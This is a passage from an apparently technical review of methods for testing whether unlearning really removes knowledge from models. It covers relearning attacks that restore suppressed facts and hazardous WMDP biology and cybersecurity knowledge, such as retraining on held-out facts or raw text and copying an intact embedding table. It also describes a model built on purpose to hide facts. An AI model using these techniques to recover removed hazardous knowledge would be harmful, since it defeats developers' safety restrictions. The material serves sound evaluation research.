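excess recovery = (restricted after − restricted before) − (never-taught after − never-taught before)

Each term is a score on the forget set, before or after the same further training. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) uses this formula for knowledge-graph embeddings. These models store a list of numbers for each entity and relation and use them to rank possible facts. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all the facts of 1 divided by the rank the model gives the right answer. A fact earns 1 if the right answer is ranked first and 1/2 if it is ranked second.

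To continue the invented example, suppose that the never-taught model goes from 8% to 30% under the training that took the restricted model from 10% to 55%. Then

excess recovery = (55 − 10) − (30 − 8) = 45 − 22 = 23 points

Almost half of the restricted model's gain would have happened anyway. Fazel and colleagues also divide the result by the amount of knowledge there was to remove, which is the original model's score minus the never-taught model's. If the original model scored 95%, the excess comes to 23/87, or about 26% of what the developer set out to erase. (Anyone who looks up the paper should know that it calls the first figure "leakage" and uses the name "excess recovery" for something else, a comparison of the share of its own earlier drop that each model regains.)

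#### Starting scores and timing

The formula can mislead when the two models start from different scores. Suppose incomplete unlearning leaves a restricted model at 40%, and it then rises to 60%. Its gain of 20 points is smaller than the never-taught model's 22, so its excess recovery is −2 points, although it ends 30 points ahead. If a method instead pushes accuracy down to zero and the model then climbs to 30%, its excess is 8 points, although it ends with the same score as the never-taught model. Siddiqui and colleagues state their standard first as a limit on how much accuracy may increase and then as a limit on the final accuracy, as if the two were the same. These limits are equivalent only when both models start from the same score, so a tester should report all four scores along with the excess.

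If both models train long enough on the forget set itself, they will learn nearly all of it, and the excess will shrink to nothing however much the restricted model had kept. Fazel and colleagues therefore track the excess throughout the further training and report its peak. They also try 48 training settings and choose the one that gives the largest excess for each method. Picking the largest of many noisy results exaggerates the excess, so they use half of a sample of 1,000 forgotten facts to choose the setting and report the result on the other half.

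Dehghani and colleagues did not guard against this. They report the largest excess in any of the ten categories, using a score that combines recovery with how well the network retains the other categories. By this measure, simple fine-tuning has an excess of +0.25 on CIFAR-100, even though its average recovery was below that of the never-taught networks. The largest of ten differences will often be positive even when no removed knowledge remains, so the average should appear next to it.

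The two models don't need the same training settings in every test. Fazel and colleagues give both the same update to find out what ordinary continued training does to a released model. Lee and colleagues want to know what a determined attacker could achieve, so they use the most effective learning rate for each model. Both approaches are fair if the search for training settings is as thorough for the never-taught model as for the restricted one.

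#### Ratios and negative results

*UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, divides each unlearned model's change by the never-taught model's change instead of subtracting one from the other. After 50 training updates on 20 examples, every unlearned model regained less than the never-taught one gained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but more on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. These are single runs, but they suggest that testing a method on one dataset is not enough. Ratios are also hard to interpret when the never-taught model barely changes. In the aeroplane experiment it gained almost nothing, so a ratio would have been enormous or undefined, while the difference was still informative, at about 50 points.

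A never-taught model represents perfect removal, so if an unlearned model learns the material more slowly (a negative excess), something other than more thorough removal must explain the difference. The unlearning may have damaged the model in general, or left its weights in a region where training makes slow progress. An attacker may be able to overcome either obstacle with better training settings.

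### Equivalent exposure

A difference in loss or accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. Shilov and colleagues point out that lowering a model's loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data than lowering it from 3 to 2. They therefore measure the restricted model's performance by how much of the forget set an ordinary model would have to train on to match it.

In the testbed of English and Spanish children's stories, the Spanish text is the forget set. A series of ordinary models was first trained on all the English text and increasing amounts of Spanish, which gave a curve relating the number of Spanish training tokens to the loss on Spanish. Because every model was trained on the same English text, the models differed as little as possible in other respects.

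Then they applied gradient masking, their form of localisation, but left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. Equivalent exposure is the number of tokens E at which

Spanish loss of an ordinary model trained on E tokens = Spanish loss of the restricted model

They found E by drawing a straight line between the two nearest points on the curve. It came to 965,000 tokens. Dividing by the amount of unlabelled text gives

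965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

The weights that remained after the deletion had learned about as much Spanish from 144 million tokens as an ordinary model learns from just under one million. Data filtering always scores 100% on this measure, because a model whose filter missed 144 million tokens is an ordinary model trained on those tokens.

The figure of 965,000 tokens probably understates the equivalent exposure somewhat, making the removal look more effective than it was. Deleting part of a network can leave it giving far too low a probability to some tokens, which would raise the Spanish loss without removing any knowledge. Shilov and colleagues correct for this elsewhere in the paper by training one adjustment per token after the deletion, but they left the correction out here to keep the comparison between model sizes simple.

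A more basic limit is that equivalent exposure, in this form, uses the loss measured before any further training, so it tests only behaviour. The trained student in the oracle-matching experiment would have had an equivalent exposure of nearly zero, because its outputs on Korean matched those of a model never trained on Korean, yet it relearned Korean quickly. A tester could address this by giving the restricted model and every model on the curve the same fine-tuning, then comparing their losses. This would show how much prior training on the material an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss after fine-tuning. It would require one short fine-tuning run for each point on the curve, which takes little compute compared with training the models.

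Shilov and colleagues call their ratio "leakage", but Fazel and colleagues use that word for excess recovery. The ratio compares amounts of text before further training, while excess recovery compares scores and depends on the effect of further training. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so leakage figures from different papers should not be compared without checking the definitions.

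### What can spoil the comparison

Both measures assume that the never-taught model differs from the restricted one only in never having learned the forget set. In practice the two models usually differ in other ways too, and some of these differences can create or hide a gap in relearning speed even though they are unrelated to the removed knowledge.

#### Facts that the model can work out

Facts in a knowledge graph help predict one another, as the nested facts in Behemoth do. Fazel and colleagues found that models never taught the forgotten facts still recovered some of them by inferring them from other facts, so they subtract that recovery from their results.

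It is less clear how often this happens with invented facts in language models. Fazel and colleagues cite a study in which a model that had never read about fictitious authors gained no knowledge of them from harmless fine-tuning. But *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that fine-tuning a never-taught model on the retain set alone may introduce knowledge of the forget set. That paper used a multiple-choice version of TOFU. Its questions concern different people, so learning some answers should not help with others. The multiple-choice format may be part of the reason, since a model can learn what right answers tend to look like without learning anything about the person.

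Subtracting the never-taught model's recovery only partly corrects for facts that can be inferred. If the restricted model kept a fact that the never-taught model can work out, both models recover it, so it adds nothing to the excess. Excess recovery therefore understates how much knowledge was left when much of the forget set can be inferred. Unconnected random facts avoid this problem, and designers who want connected facts can score the inferable ones separately.

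Both models must also get the same further training, chosen without looking at how the restricted model responds to it. Otherwise the text may happen to suit one model better. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* found that relearning depends heavily on whether the fine-tuning data has the same format as the data used for unlearning, even when the information is the same. A never-taught model has not been through unlearning, so it has no such sensitivity. The restricted model's advantage over it could be large with one format and almost absent with another, so it is safer to try several.

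#### Unequal general ability

Unlearning often damages a model, and the damage may slow all of its later learning. An unlearned model that relearns the forget set no faster than a healthy model that was never taught it may therefore still retain some of the knowledge, because the damage can offset the speed advantage that knowledge gives.

Shilov and colleagues faced this problem in a larger experiment, in which they removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The gradient-masked model was slightly worse at general knowledge than the models trained on filtered data. They therefore compared it with checkpoints of the filtered models that were equally bad at general knowledge, saved about 8,000 and 8,500 steps into a run of nearly 9,700. When they fine-tuned all of them on biology, the gradient-masked model still took about as long to relearn it as the model whose training data had only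 the biology articles removed. General weakness therefore does not seem to explain its slow relearning.

This control takes little extra compute, because most training runs save checkpoints anyway. But an earlier checkpoint may respond differently to fine-tuning than a finished model of the same ability, because training normally lowers the learning rate towards the end and the checkpoint was saved before that process was complete.

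Ability can also change during relearning. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the update that restored the missing category lowered the never-taught networks' accuracy on the other categories by almost eight points. An update can raise the forget-set score simply by making the model give forget-set answers to every input, so the model needs testing on the retain set before and after relearning.

#### Unequal training length

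The never-taught model has less training data because it omits the forget set. The experimenter can accept a shorter training run or replace the forget set with other text, but either choice creates another difference between this model and the one trained on the forget set.

In the language setting, Lee and colleagues trained the original model on 2 billion tokens and the never-taught model on only 1 billion. The trained student's advantage might therefore come partly from more training of any kind. In the arithmetic setting, they replaced the withheld material with English text, so both models trained for 1,000 steps and read the same share of addition and subtraction. The result was the same, so training length is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

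Even there, the trained student was matched after its original training, while the never-taught model and the random student each had only one round of training. It would be cleaner to train a second never-taught model for as long as the original and then match it to the first. That second model would have had as much training as the trained student without ever having been taught to multiply.

Filling the gap creates its own problem. When Shilov and colleagues trained their filtered Wikipedia models for as many steps as the unfiltered one, the filtered models became better at general knowledge because they spent more of their training on it. In a small artificial world, the experimenter can train the never-taught model both with and without the gap filled. If the two versions relearn at similar speeds, the choice between them doesn't matter.

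#### A general skill at learning such facts

A model that has lost every removed fact may still have the mechanisms for learning facts of that kind. It would then relearn them faster than a model that was never taught them, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the facts were still in the weights.

The way to check is to teach both models brand-new facts of the same kind, for example the birth cities of people whom neither has read about. The experimenter should draw these people at random from the same pool as the forget set before any training, so that the two groups are equally hard. The part of the excess that belongs to the removed facts themselves is then

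(restricted model's gain on removed facts − its gain on new facts) − (never-taught model's gain on removed facts − its gain on new facts)

The removed facts and the new facts are both unfamiliar to the never-taught model, so its gains on the two groups should be about equal. In the invented example, suppose it gains 22 points on each group, while the restricted model gains 45 points on the removed facts and 35 on the new ones. The restricted model's excess gain on the removed facts is then 45 − 22 = 23 points. Of these, (45 − 35) − (22 − 22) = 10 points are specific to the removed facts, and the other 13 come from a general skill.

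If the developer claims that the weights no longer contain the facts, only the 10 points are evidence against the claim, and those 13 points don't count. All 23 count if the claim is about how hard it is to bring the facts back.

No unlearning experiment appears to have used this control yet. The closest work is *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), which studies models that forget older facts as they keep learning new material. It compared how fast a model relearned previously taught facts with how fast it learned control facts, and ran a pool of fresh facts through the same procedure. It also included questions to which the model had first learned a plausible but wrong answer. Practice with the question gave no detectable advantage by itself. The models learned the right answer faster only when they had learned it before, which is the kind of evidence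 an unlearning test needs.

For a language or a skill, the equivalent of a new fact is another language or skill. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on one language and then on another, to imitate children who are adopted abroad and lose their first language. Models that had started with German relearned it faster than models that had started with English learned it. Both groups had lost an earlier language, so the advantage came from the earlier training on German in particular. The advantage was smallest when the experimenters swapped the earliest layers with another model's, which suggests that much of what remained was stored there.

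The same control would help the oracle-matching experiment. The trained student had learned two languages and the never-taught model only one, and learning two may make any further language easier to learn. Teaching both models Japanese would show how much of the trained student's advantage was specific to Korean. Worlds that keep some facts out of all training, such as Kaleem's with its 48 unused people, already contain the material for this control, and running it would take only a few extra short fine-tuning runs.

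## Retraining on some removed facts and testing the others

When a tester retrains a model on the facts it was meant to lose, some of the improvement comes from the retraining itself, and measuring how much requires a comparison model that was never taught those facts. Deeb and Roger's test largely avoids this problem. They retrain the model on some of the removed facts and ask only about the rest. They chose facts that can't be guessed from one another, so the retraining can't teach the answers. If the model answers correctly, the answers must already have been in its weights.

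### How the test works

Their simplest dataset, Random Birthdays, pairs randomly generated names with random birth years. Learning that Aidan Li was born in 1965 is no help with the birth year of Alla Nelles. The test has five steps:

1. Choose facts that are independent in this sense and that the model knows.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Divide them at random into five splits of 157 facts.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on four of the splits, or 628 facts.
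5. Ask it about the 157 facts in the fifth.

Retraining can expose hidden facts because the developer applied the same unlearning to all of them. If the unlearning left the birth years in the weights and only added a general tendency not to produce them, retraining on 628 people should also weaken that tendency for the other 157. If the unlearning erased the birth years, the weights no longer contain those of the other 157 for retraining to uncover.

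Using independent facts also allows much heavier retraining. Earlier relearning tests either used very few examples or risked teaching the model the answers they were testing. However, the method works only for independent facts. It can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with others.

#### Facts and formats

Deeb and Roger used three sets of facts that Llama 3 8B, their main model, already knew from pretraining. The first consists of major 20th-century events and their years. The second comes from MMLU, a broad exam, whose subjects they grouped into ten categories with little in common. They used four categories for retraining, one for testing and five as the retain set. The third consists of WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. They discarded questions that tested a skill or resembled another question too closely,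 which left 785 of 3,260. Random Birthdays is the only set they had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with four-option multiple-choice questions, because unlearning should remove a fact, not just one phrasing of it. They tried gradient difference, RMU, and training the model on sentences that state each of the wrong options. Their main results cover only unlearned models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set.

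#### Settings and error

The retraining ran at six learning rates, each double the one before, for six passes through the data. Deeb and Roger kept the best score and averaged it over two choices of test split. With 2 × 157 answers, the margin of error is at most

1.96 × √(0.25 / 314) ≈ 0.055

or about 5.5 percentage points, where 0.25 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer at 50% accuracy, the worst case. This margin doesn't allow for picking the best of 36 scores on the test facts themselves, which makes recovery look slightly larger than it is.

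#### The recovery rate

They summarise each result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts. The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format can raise its score too. The rate doesn't fall to zero when removal is perfect, however. If the original model scores 65%, an unlearned model that guesses among four options scores 25%, and its recovery rate is 25/65, or 38%. Subtracting 25 points from both accuracies would correct for this.

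### What Deeb and Roger found in 2024

For all three sets of pretrained facts, every unlearning method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Gradient difference and RMU had lowered accuracy considerably before retraining, so they would have looked successful on an ordinary exam.

Deeb and Roger made the unlearning stronger to test whether the need to protect the retain set had limited it. Even when RMU damaged the model so badly that retain accuracy fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the knowledge of historical dates. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the unlearned Zephyr model that RMU's developers had released.

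On the invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were both below 35%. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never read the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. A model that knows nearly all the birthdays scores close to 100%, so a recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy of roughly 35% or less, not much better than the never-taught model. Learning 628 of the birthdays barely helped that model with the rest, which also confirms that the birthdays are close to independent.

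Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes it easy for unlearning to reverse. But the contrast between pretrained and fine-tuned facts may be less clear than their experiment suggests. In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) repeated the birthday test on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. Gradient ascent cut accuracy from 99.3% to 23.5%, and retraining raised it to 87.2%. Gradient difference unlearned the facts only weakly, leaving accuracy at 64.9%, and retraining raised it to 80.2%. Unlearning evidently doesn't always remove fine-tuned facts so easily, and the outcome may depend on the model version and the unlearning settings.

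The result can also depend on small flaws in the data. In an early version of Random Birthdays, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining did recover the birthdays after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared. They don't explain why so few duplicates mattered so much. Checking an artificial world for repeated names before any training would catch this flaw.

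### A model built to hide facts

A test that finds nothing is informative only if it would have detected hidden knowledge, so Deeb and Roger built a positive control, a model they knew still held the facts. They fine-tuned the first half of the layers on the birthdays, with the second half frozen, until accuracy reached 98%. Then they froze the first half and unlearned with gradient difference on the second. The unlearning could not change the weights in which the model had stored the birthdays, so it could only stop later layers from using that information.

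They also made the hiding selective by using other people's birthdays as the retain set, so the model could not simply learn to withhold all birth years. This took many attempts. The best version scored 35% on the removed birthdays and 82% on those it was meant to keep.

Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the held-out removed birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test can detect fairly selective hiding. But the unlearning still treated all the removed birthdays as one group. Deeb and Roger expect that retraining could fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because undoing the hiding for one fact would not undo it for the others.

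### Suppressing facts in stages

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tried to create roughly this kind of separation. They think ordinary unlearning adds a single mechanism, an "inhibitor", that suppresses everything in the forget set, and that retraining on any part of the set disables the inhibitor and brings back the rest.

Their method divides the forget set into groups and unlearns them in stages. With two groups, A and B, the first stage unlearns A while training the model to keep B. This should produce an inhibitor that acts only on A. The second stage unlearns both groups and may add an inhibitor for B alone or one that covers both. Retraining on B disables whatever the second stage added, but the first-stage inhibitor still suppresses A. Retraining on A disables the first-stage inhibitor and any shared one, so B may come back.

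#### Two small worlds

In the first world, a classifier with 145 parameters sorts points in a plane into clusters and background. Each cluster belongs to group A, group B or the retain set, and unlearning a group means training the classifier to label its clusters as background. The second world consists of sequences made up of the tokens a, b and r. After a or b, the next token is r 90% of the time, and after r it is usually a or b, with equal probability. A one-layer transformer with 4,288 parameters learns these patterns. Group A is what follows a, group B is what follows b, and unlearning a group means training the transformer to treat all three tokens as equally likely to come next after that group's token.

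| World | Retrained on | Tested on | Accuracy after ordinary unlearning and retraining | Accuracy after layered unlearning and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | B | A | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Points in a plane | A | B | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Three tokens | B | A | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Three tokens | A | B | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Before retraining, accuracy on the removed groups was about 0.01 in the plane and 0.33 with the three tokens.

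For the plane, retraining the layered model on A brings B back almost completely. A tester who retrained it only on B would find A at 0.30 and might wrongly conclude that most of the removed knowledge was gone. With the three tokens, the protection worked in both directions, and Qian and colleagues traced it to the attention layer. When they copied the layered model's attention weights into an ordinarily unlearned model, accuracy on A after retraining on B fell from 0.75 to 0.52.

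Neither world meets Deeb and Roger's requirement that the facts be independent. Nearby clusters share some of the classifier's features, and Qian and colleagues found that recovery increased with the overlap between groups. In the token world, A and B follow the same rule, so a model that relearns that r follows b may also apply this to a. Some of the recovery could therefore be new learning. The comparison between ordinary and layered unlearning is still useful because both models got the same retraining.

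#### Language models and raw text

Qian and colleagues also applied the method to Zephyr, dividing the WMDP questions into three groups. When they retrained on the last group and tested the first, accuracy was 43% after ordinary RMU and 26%, about chance, after layered RMU. When they retrained on the first group and tested the last, layered RMU did slightly worse, with accuracy of 50% compared with 45% after ordinary RMU.

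Retraining on raw text about the subject recovered more knowledge from the RMU models than retraining on multiple-choice questions. The gain was about 5 points on average for ordinary RMU. For layered RMU, it was about 10 points when retraining on later groups and testing on earlier ones, and 6 points the other way round. In one case, accuracy on the first group after retraining on the second was 31% with questions and 44% with raw text, so most of the apparent protection came from the choice of retraining format. Raw text had no consistent advantage against SimNPO, another unlearning method. A passage can also contain more than the fact its question covers, so it is more likely to teach some of the held-out answers.

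These experiments never split a group between retraining and testing, so they show what someone who has only part of the removed material could recover. A tester can make the test harder to pass by drawing the retraining facts at random from every stage. If the inhibitor explanation is right, this should disable all the inhibitors at once. A developer could respond by using more stages, up to one per fact, but the model has to distinguish each group from every other, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of groups.

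### Newer methods that do better on the test

Several groups have since used the test, or a variant of it, to develop unlearning methods that better withstand retraining. Guo and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning changes a few "cover layers" that block the output, while leaving the knowledge in other layers. After a first round of unlearning, they put selected blocks of layers back into the original model, freeze everything else, and unlearn again, so that the unlearning can't rely on cover layers. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, steer the unlearning away from patterns in the activations that many passages share. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, also edit the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model.

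| Study | Removed knowledge | Method | Original accuracy | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Dates of events | RMU | 63% | 24% | 68% |
| Guo and colleagues | Dates of events | Block re-insertion | 63% | 26% | 36% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Dates of events | RMU | 68% | 33% | 64% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Dates of events | RMU with update filter | 68% | 31% | 37% |
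| Xiao and colleagues | Dates of events | RMU with update and loss filters | 68% | 32% | 34% |
| Suslik and colleagues | 18 subjects | RMU | 84% | 23% | 70% |
| Suslik and colleagues | 18 subjects | RMU with embedding edit | 84% | 22% | 47% |
| Suslik and colleagues | 18 subjects | MLP and embedding edits | 84% | 29% | 35% |

These results are all for 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, and random guessing would score 25%. Ordinary RMU failed in all three studies, as it had for Deeb and Roger.

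#### Block re-insertion

How well block re-insertion works depends on its settings. When Guo and colleagues varied the number of blocks and the share they treated, accuracy on the dates after retraining ranged from 15% to 50%. Their measure of recovery, accuracy after retraining minus accuracy before it, has the same weakness as excess recovery when the starting scores differ. On the birthdays, retraining raised accuracy by 7 points both after block re-insertion, where it ended at 43.9%, and after a method called negative preference optimisation, where it ended at 78.3%.

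Low recovery can also mean that unlearning broke the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports three such models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, that regained at most about 1 point on the forget set in a relearning attack because they never recovered from the damage. But a Zephyr model broken by gradient ascent regained 17 points, while its general accuracy rose from 26% to 55%. A tester should therefore not count a broken model as a pass.

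#### Shared and fact-specific directions

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation of why retraining on some facts restores others. They took a model's activations on the forget set and found the directions in which these vary most. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Using a linear approximation of training, they derive the share of the change along direction k that retraining reverses:

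share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·t)

Here σₖ² is the variance along the direction, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. When retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Dominant directions reflect features that many passages share, such as topic and syntax, while minor directions reflect what is particular to a passage. Retraining on some facts therefore pushes the activations back along the dominant directions for the other facts too.

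This led them to two filters. The update filter, from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025), removes the dominant directions from each change to the weights. Xiao and colleagues added a loss filter, which removes the dominant directions from the activations before the unlearning loss is calculated. On the dates, most of the drop in accuracy after retraining came from the update filter, which lowered it from 64.3% to 37.4%. Adding the loss filter lowered it to 33.7%, while the loss filter alone left it at 54.9%. With both filters, the model scored 57% on MMLU, compared with 65% for the original, though another base method achieved a similar result on the dates while lowering the MMLU score by only about one point.

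An accuracy of 33.7%, only 2 points higher than before retraining, is a good result by the standard of this test. But if the explanation is that unlearning mainly changes what is particular to each passage, retraining on other passages can't reverse the change, so the held-out test can't show whether a fact is gone or merely hidden. This is close to the case Deeb and Roger warned about, in which a method hides each fact separately. With invented facts, a tester could then retrain the model on the held-out facts themselves and compare its progress with that of a model that was never taught them.

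#### Editing the embeddings

Suslik and colleagues removed whole subjects, such as Harry Potter, baseball and the Second World War. They then retrained on paragraphs about the subject that left out direct answers to the test questions. This guards less well against teaching the model the answers than retraining on independent facts does, because a paragraph about Harry Potter may help a model work out an answer that the paragraph doesn't state. They also used a single learning rate and two passes and didn't search for the most effective attack, so a stronger one might have recovered more.

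Adding the embedding edit to RMU lowered accuracy after retraining to 47% on both models, from 70% on Llama and 56% on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters). Combining the embedding edit with direct edits to the MLP layers gave the lowest accuracy after retraining on Llama, 35%. With this combination, retraining raised accuracy by only 6 points on each model.

The Gemma result shows that a model can do well on a retraining test while an exact copy of what the developer erased remains in its weights. Gemma normally uses one table of numbers both to read input tokens and to predict output tokens. Suslik and colleagues edited only the input copy, because even small changes to the output copy badly damaged the model's writing. The output copy therefore still contained the parts of the embeddings they had erased from the input copy. They acknowledge that an attacker could copy the intact table over the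 edited one. Ordinary retraining didn't do this, and recovered little.

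## Continued training on data that omits the removed material

Most of the training a released model goes through is unrelated to what its developer removed. A bank may fine-tune it on customer letters, or the developer may train it on another year of news. If such training brings back removed knowledge (benign relearning), the knowledge can return without anyone trying to recover it. Such a return is also fairly easy to interpret, because text that neither contains nor implies the answers can't teach them.

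### How fine-tuning hides a skill

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied how fine-tuning affects a skill in models simple enough to analyze in detail. They built some models with Tracr, which translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so that the model has exactly the skill they programmed. They trained others from scratch on strings generated by a formal grammar whose rules each apply with a fixed probability.

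In Jain and colleagues' main example, a model learned in pretraining mostly to count how often the letter a occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, they planted a spurious attribute, a regularity unrelated to the task, by giving each string exactly one more b than a. The model could then answer correctly by counting a as before and adding 1. A string with four a's and nine b's would expose this shortcut, because the model would answer 5.

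When only one pretraining example in a thousand had involved counting b, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings with the planted regularity. Its accuracy at counting a also collapsed, so an ordinary test would have suggested that the old skill was gone. But at the lower of two learning rates, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored that accuracy and made the model worse at counting b. Linear probes could also recover the number of a's from the activations. In the Tracr models, the attention layers still picked out the letter a after gentle fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for the small addition that fine-tuning makes to an intact skill. The higher learning rate damaged the skill itself more, at least when b had been rare in pretraining.

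They also took models that had spent 10,000 steps learning to count b and trained them to count a again. For comparison, they took a model pretrained to count b and taught it to count a. The retrained models counted a perfectly within 100 to 1,000 steps if b had been common in pretraining, and after about 3,000 if it had been rare. The comparison model needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. Having once learned to count a therefore made relearning faster in both cases, though it saved only a third of the steps when b had been rare.

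A second experiment used models that write children's stories with features such as a plot twist. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. One removal procedure reduced twists to 12% of stories, the same share as in a model never taught to write them. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56% or 44%, depending on the learning rate used for removal, compared with 31% for the never-taught model. By 3,000 steps the never-taught model had caught up. Almost all of these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each is probably based on about 16 stories, which would make a 25-point gap a difference of about four stories. The retrained models' loss, which is better evidence, fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the never-taught model never reached.

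Reverse training uses examples of the removed skill, so these results show that the skill was still stored but not that unrelated training would bring it back. Jain and colleagues warn that it could, because a wrapper is so small. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tests this in a toy network that computes logical clauses, which are combinations of true-or-false inputs. After the experimenters erased one clause, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses restored it.

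This could happen because the erasure leaves the weights in such a delicate state that almost any change disturbs it. Or training on the other clauses might systematically undo the erasure, because all the clauses rely on overlapping weights. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenters measured what fraction of the weight change during fine-tuning lay along the same line as the change made by the erasure. A random change would mostly have pointed elsewhere. The fraction was close to 1 in every condition, so fine-tuning had largely reversed the erasure.

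### How far the weights have moved

Siddiqui and colleagues found the same thing on real images. Many of their aeroplane classifiers regained the forget set after fine-tuning on the retain set alone. The result was similar when the 500 forgotten photographs came from all ten categories, and somewhat weaker when they replaced the retain set with photographs that the network had never been trained on. The original weights suited both the retain set and the forget set, so more training on the retain set may pull the network back towards those weights.

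If so, a network that has moved further from its original weights should be harder to pull back. Siddiqui and colleagues tested two ways of predicting this before any relearning. One is the ordinary distance between the two sets of weights:

distance = √( Σ (unlearned weight − original weight)² )

The methods that failed worst had generally moved the weights least.

The other is linear mode connectivity. The experimenter mixes the two networks weight by weight,

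mixed weights = (1 − m) × original weights + m × unlearned weights

and measures accuracy as m goes from 0 to 1. If accuracy stays high all the way, the networks are linearly connected. If it collapses somewhere in between, a barrier separates them. There was a barrier between the original network and the never-taught one, even though both had started from the same random weights. There was none for SCRUB, a popular unlearning method that pushes the network's outputs on the forget set away from the original outputs. SCRUB was also among the methods that retraining reversed most completely.

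Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods to increase distance or create a barrier. One added random noise to every weight and repaired the damage by training on the retain set, and another included the distance in the training objective. Both made networks much more resistant to relearning than existing methods did. A method that raised the loss halfway between the two networks produced a large barrier but little distance, and it protected less against relearning. Distance therefore seems to predict resistance better than the barrier does. The most resistant networks also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

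#### Which weights have moved

Distance can't be the whole explanation, since adding noise moves a model a long way without aiming at any particular knowledge. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that what matters is which weights have changed. Much of a language model consists of linear layers, in which each weight W connects an input j to an output i. The training signal for that weight is

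change in loss per unit of Wᵢⱼ = (error signal at output i) × (activation of input j)

If input j is zero on all the training text, the product is zero and the weight doesn't change. An edit to weights whose inputs are nonzero on the forget set but zero on the retain set should therefore remain after any amount of training on the retain set.

Chen and colleagues turn this into a score that can be calculated without a relearning run. The score is high if unlearning mainly changed weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, and low if it mainly changed other weights. They calculated it for 30 unlearned versions of two small Llama models that had learned the TOFU authors, then measured how much knowledge came back after training on a mixture of forget and retain data. The rank correlation with recovered knowledge was −0.78 for their score and −0.36 for distance, where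 −1 would be a perfect prediction. Without the models produced by their own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

Part of this success comes from telling apart two kinds of method. Methods that set selected weights to zero (pruning) score far higher than methods that change all the weights a little, and the score ranks the latter only coarsely, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. But their results do include cases in which training on the retain set recovers nothing. They unlearned the cybersecurity questions of WMDP in a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5:

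| Unlearning method | Cybersecurity accuracy after unlearning | After training on the retain set | General knowledge (MMLU) after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% |
| RMU | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Selective pruning, an older method | 51.5% | 51.3% | 76.4% |
| Chen and colleagues' pruning | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

RMU lost most of its effect, while neither pruned model regained the removed knowledge. However, the older pruning method had removed little, and the newer one lowered general knowledge by 12 points. The protection also depends on the later training text, because text about the removed subject would activate the inactive inputs, and the weights attached to them could then change. If the knowledge does not return under ordinary training, a tester has learned that this training data does not undo the restriction. That is useful, but the knowledge may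 still be in the model.

### Shared topic or shared sentence form

When the training text overlaps with the removed material, the kind of overlap matters. The best-known study, *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), emphasised subject matter. It considered an attacker who can fine-tune an unlearned model, on their own computers or through a company's fine-tuning service, but has only text that doesn't answer the test questions. Hu and colleagues call all such attacks benign relearning, including those that use other parts of the forget set.

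In one experiment, researchers used gradient ascent to make a model forget ten TOFU authors, and chose one book by each author as the target. They then fine-tuned the model on question-answer pairs about the same authors that never mentioned that book. When asked to complete a list of one author's famous books, the unlearned model invented a title. After fine-tuning, it gave the correct one, "Le Petit Sultan". Another experiment tested whether a model could recover the name "Hermione Granger" after training on Harry Potter excerpts that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger".

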